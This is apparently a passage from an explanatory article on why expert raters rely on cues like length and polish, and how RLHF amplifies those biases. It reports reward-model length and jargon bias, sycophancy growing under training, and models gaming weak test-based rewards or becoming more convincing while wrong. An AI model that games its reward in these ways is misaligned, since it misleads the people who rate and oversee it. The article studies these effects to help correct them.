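Telling raters which criterion to judge does not prevent the halo effect that Hosking and colleagues found. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites several other studies in which ratings depended on features that people had not been asked to judge.

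Safety ratings might be more independent of preferences if clinicians rated safety before choosing an answer, or if one group rated safety and another voted. Clinicians could also answer narrower questions, such as whether the dose is correct and whether the answer mentions symptoms that need urgent care. A pleasant style is less likely to sway them when a question has a definite answer, but someone has to decide in advance which details matter, and a checklist can miss an error that nobody expected.

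## Why experts still rely on cues, and what training on their ratings does

Experts may rely on superficial cues because these cues were useful for judging human work. A colleague who writes a long, well-organised report has usually spent time on it, and people who take their time tend to check their facts too. A language model can write an equally long, well-organised report in seconds, whether or not the content is right.

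### When a careful look is evidence

Suppose 70% of the answers an expert gets from colleagues are sound, and that 80% of the sound answers look careful, compared with 40% of the unsound ones. Out of 100 answers, 56 are sound and look careful, and 12 are unsound and look careful. An answer that looks careful is therefore sound in 56 cases out of 68, or 82%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same result:

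P(sound | careful look) = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82

Suppose a language model's answers are also sound 70% of the time, but all of them look careful. The probability of looking careful is then 1 for both sound and unsound answers, instead of 0.8 and 0.4. The formula gives 0.70, so a careful look should not change the expert's belief that an answer is sound. An expert who still relies on that look as before expects 18 unsound answers in 100, but 30 are unsound.

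This mistake can also affect whether the expert checks an answer. Suppose a check takes 12 minutes and always finds an error, while a missed error adds an hour of work later. If 30% of answers are unsound, checking saves 18 minutes on average, more than the check takes. If the expert thinks only 18% are unsound, the expected saving is about 11 minutes, and a busy expert would skip the check. An answer's look can therefore lead the expert to miss errors that a check would have found.

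In 2004, Kruger and colleagues tested whether people treat effort as a sign of quality. They told people that one painting had taken 4 hours and another 26, and varied which was which. People tended to prefer the painting they thought had taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on effort as much as novices did. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2023 replication in which the painting experiment held up, but a similar one with a poem failed at first and gave mixed results on a second attempt. Judging paintings and poems is also a matter of taste, with no wrong answers.

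### When good writing became cheap

Hiring records show more clearly how a cue can lose its value. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were common, tailoring an application more closely to the job, by one standard deviation, improved a worker's chances as much as cutting their bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion.

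*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used data from the same site, which launched its own AI tool for writing applications in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. It fell even for applications written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which ones had used it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores.

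The fall was larger among employers who had recently hired in the same field, which suggests that experienced judges can learn to discount a cue. But experience in hiring programmers differs from expertise in programming. Employers also see how the work turns out, while a clinician who chooses between two model answers may never learn which was right.

A cue can even become evidence that an answer is unsound. If 60% of sound answers and 80% of unsound ones looked careful, a careful look should lower an expert's confidence that an answer is sound from 70% to 64%. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a similar reversal in scientific papers. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of help from a language model, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions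 to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, followed the same pattern.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex model-written language often disguises weak research. But they measured quality by whether papers were published and how reviewers scored them, so the language cannot have fooled those reviewers very well. The reviewers may have noticed the weak research or disliked the style. The study is also correlational, and its method of detecting model-written text is imperfect.

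### Longer answers contain more errors

Length is a poor sign of accuracy in model answers. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, varying only the requested length. An automatic checker split each biography into single facts and looked for support on Wikipedia, then through Google. It found support for 94.5% of the facts at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In descriptions of other subjects, such as viruses, the supported share fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

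If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has nearly nine times as many unsupported facts as a 100-word one, but also nearly five times as many supported ones. A reader who wants a full account may still prefer the longer one. Length can therefore be a good sign that an answer covers its subject and a weak sign that it contains errors.

The researchers tested three possible reasons for the decline. Early mistakes did not spread, since putting a false first sentence into a biography hardly changed the share of supported facts in the rest. A longer stretch of preceding text did not make the next section less accurate either. But GPT-4o made more errors when it wrote 400 words about one part of a person's life than when it divided them between two parts. The researchers conclude that the model runs out of well-learned facts and fills the remaining space with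 less certain ones.

The checker agreed with human fact-checkers on 89% of facts, so its error rate was about as high as the error rates it was measuring. Longer biographies may contain more obscure facts that are true but hard to confirm, which would exaggerate the decline. The results come from one 2024 model that had to write to a set length.

### Too little time to check

Even an expert who knows a cue is no longer reliable may not have time to check the answer properly. Clinicians on MedArena typically voted in under a minute, too quickly to read both answers in full. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, people had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,800 words), which would have taken about 15 minutes to read in full.

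Paying judges more for correct verdicts may not help much under such limits. Those judges earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The students who judged programs could earn $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one when they reported full confidence. Both groups still made many errors, but the study had no group on flat pay, so we can't tell how many errors the bonuses prevented.

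Giving experts more time doesn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI's contractors and the professionals in GDPval worked far more slowly, yet the contractors missed many planted bugs, and formatting still mattered to the professionals. None of these studies randomly gave some experts more time or pay than others, so they don't measure how much either would help.

### Questions the rater cannot answer

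Extra time helps experts who lack the knowledge to check an answer only if they can look that knowledge up. Several of the experiments described earlier tested whether a lack of knowledge makes people with advanced training rely on cues. Irrelevant neuroscience did not impress neuroscientists, and a meaningless equation impressed people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences more than it impressed scientists. Knowledge protected less against wrong advice about chest X-rays, which misled radiologists as well as other doctors.

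Voting sites may make this problem worse by letting people ask their own questions. A clinician who uses MedArena for help with a real case has probably chosen a question they can't easily answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest that someone who asks a question based on a mistaken belief may also prefer the answer that agrees with it. They predict that models would learn to agree with mistaken beliefs less often if other people rated the answers, but they did not test this. However, those raters would know less about what the person asking needed.

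### Criteria that invite the cue, and impressions that spread

The wording of a criterion can also encourage raters to rely on a cue. In the trial of padded peer reviews, experts' scores for coverage rose more than their scores for any other criterion, which is evidence that length affects some criteria more than others. But every evaluator used the same form, so the trial can't show whether a narrower question, such as "Which important points are missing?", would have reduced the effect.

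A rater's impression of a text on one criterion can also affect their scores on others, as Hosking and colleagues found with crowdworkers. The best evidence from experts is again the padding trial, where padded versions scored higher for substantiation. The organisers assigned the versions at random, so unless the difference was due to chance, the padding caused it. The padding may have given evaluators a good general impression, or they may have mistaken repeated text for evidence.

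### How a cue gets into the learned reward

When developers train a model on ratings, an answer's quality can differ from the rating people give it, and both can differ from the reward model's score. Wen and colleagues point out that a model can exploit the reward model without fooling anyone. If it learns to write summaries that score well but are barely readable, people will reject them. The danger is greater when the reward model shares a weakness with the people who check the finished product.

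A simple formula for the learned reward is

reward = q + b × c

Here q is the quality of an answer, c is the amount of the cue in it, and b is the weight of the cue. If b is zero, the cue has no effect on training.

A reward model can give a cue positive weight even if raters ignore it. Suppose clinicians reward only useful advice, and longer answers usually contain more of it. A reward model can detect length much more easily than useful advice, so it may learn to reward length. The same confounding affects style control. Expert raters, however careful, would not prevent it unless the data included enough long answers they had rejected and short ones they had chosen.

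Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models can give higher scores to answers with features that people dislike. They tested four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature.

| Feature | Reward models chose the answer with more of it | People chose the answer with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

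In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Other qualities of the answers may explain this slight preference, but the reward models could still learn to associate jargon with preferred answers.

The people in the table were crowdworkers, and each of their figures comes from about 90 pairs. In the study's only comparison with experts, three of the researchers judged vague answers about research on language technology, and the reward models disagreed with their majority verdict more than half the time. The reward models exaggerated only some preferences. They favoured lists about as much as the crowdworkers did, and flattering answers slightly less.

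### Why training enlarges a small preference

Training can turn a small weight on a cue into a large change in the answers if the cue is easier to improve than quality. Suppose the cue's weight, b, is 0.4, and one point of quality takes as much training as ten points of the cue. The same amount of training could then raise quality by one point, for a reward of 1, or raise the cue by ten points, for a reward of 4 with no improvement in quality.

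In this example, the same effort raises the reward more when it goes into the cue than into quality whenever b is above 0.1. At a weight of 0.15, experts choosing between two equally good answers would pick the one with one more point of the cue only about 54% of the time. Few people would notice such a slight preference, yet training would still favour the cue. Real training is less clear-cut, because many changes affect both quality and the cue, and further gains usually become harder.

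Shapira and colleagues describe the effect more exactly. RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. In an ideal version of this training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

original probability × exp(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model pads half of its answers, and the padding raises the reward by 0.4 without affecting quality. At β = 1, it would pad 60% of its answers, which matches the share of votes that such a padded answer would win against a plain one. At β = 5, the share would be 88%, and at β = 10, 98%. By then, padding would be useless for telling good answers from bad ones, because nearly all answers would have it.

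The researchers prove that training makes a feature more common whenever answers with that feature tend to have a higher exp(β × reward). The feature doesn't have to cause the high reward. If the original model always or never produces the feature, this kind of training cannot change how often it appears.

The effect of weak training also depends on how strongly raters reject the worst answers. For example, padded answers might win 55% of the votes in 95 pairs out of 100, but only 1% in the other five, where the padding contains an obvious error. The average log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning) would then be slightly below zero, so weak training would not increase padding even though padded answers win most pairs. Experts who reliably reject the worst answers could therefore offset a mild general preference for padding. Stronger training gives more weight to the highest-scoring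 answers, so a few padded answers with very high scores could cause padding to increase.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on answers that agree with a user's false belief. For 30% to 40% of the questions, reward models gave these answers a higher average score than correct ones. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As predicted, agreement became more common on the questions where it had the higher average score and less common on the rest.

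In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training on a learned reward doubled the average length of answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Hosking and colleagues suggested that RLHF may also make models sound more assertive, and the students in Wen's study approved more wrong programs after the model was trained. None of these studies trained a model on ratings from established professionals, so the size of the effect with their ratings is uncertain. The formulas apply to any group of raters, but b may be smaller for experts.

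### Correcting for style

Developers can reduce the damage by changing the reward. The same study of Qwen3-8B tested a method that rescales rewards to discourage unnecessary length. After training with this method, answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before, while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their reward models with extra training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a feature such as jargon, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. When they treated length, jargon and vagueness together, the preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human figure. The preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human figure. Scores on a general test of reward models dropped by only about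 0.9%. But they did not use the corrected reward models to train a language model.

That last step matters because when one cue no longer raises the reward, training may strengthen another. In the earlier example, suppose a confident tone has a weight of 0.2 and is as easy to increase as length. Once developers remove the reward for length, a more confident tone becomes the easiest way to raise the reward, adding twice as much as the same effort spent on quality.

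Lamparth, Fein and colleagues saw a similar effect in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) when they trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. The researchers suggest that it discouraged the model from hedging. Shorter answers may also have left less room for reasoning, although accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

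Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the model to another cue. This holds even if the testers know the real quality of every answer, because training leads the model to write new answers outside that set. Developers therefore have to train a model with the corrected reward and check its answers for other cues as well as for quality. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough evidence of this kind.

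Some corrections fail even on a fixed benchmark. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, to test a correction meant to reduce the correlation between score and answer length. The correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for one reward model and did not change significantly for two others. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better.

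### Rewards that a computer can check

For some tasks, developers can avoid relying on raters' preferences by using a reward that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a proof. A confident comment does not help a wrong program pass. Shapira and colleagues argue that if such a reward still favours bad answers, the check is badly specified. This happened when Wen's team rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, which was easier than writing a correct program.

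Such checks cover only what someone has thought to specify. A computer could confirm that a dose is within the safe range much more easily than it could check whether a doctor should first have asked if the patient was pregnant. For questions like that, developers still need judgements from people or from other models, and models' judgements can be biased too. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose between answers, the models picked the more flattering one about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.
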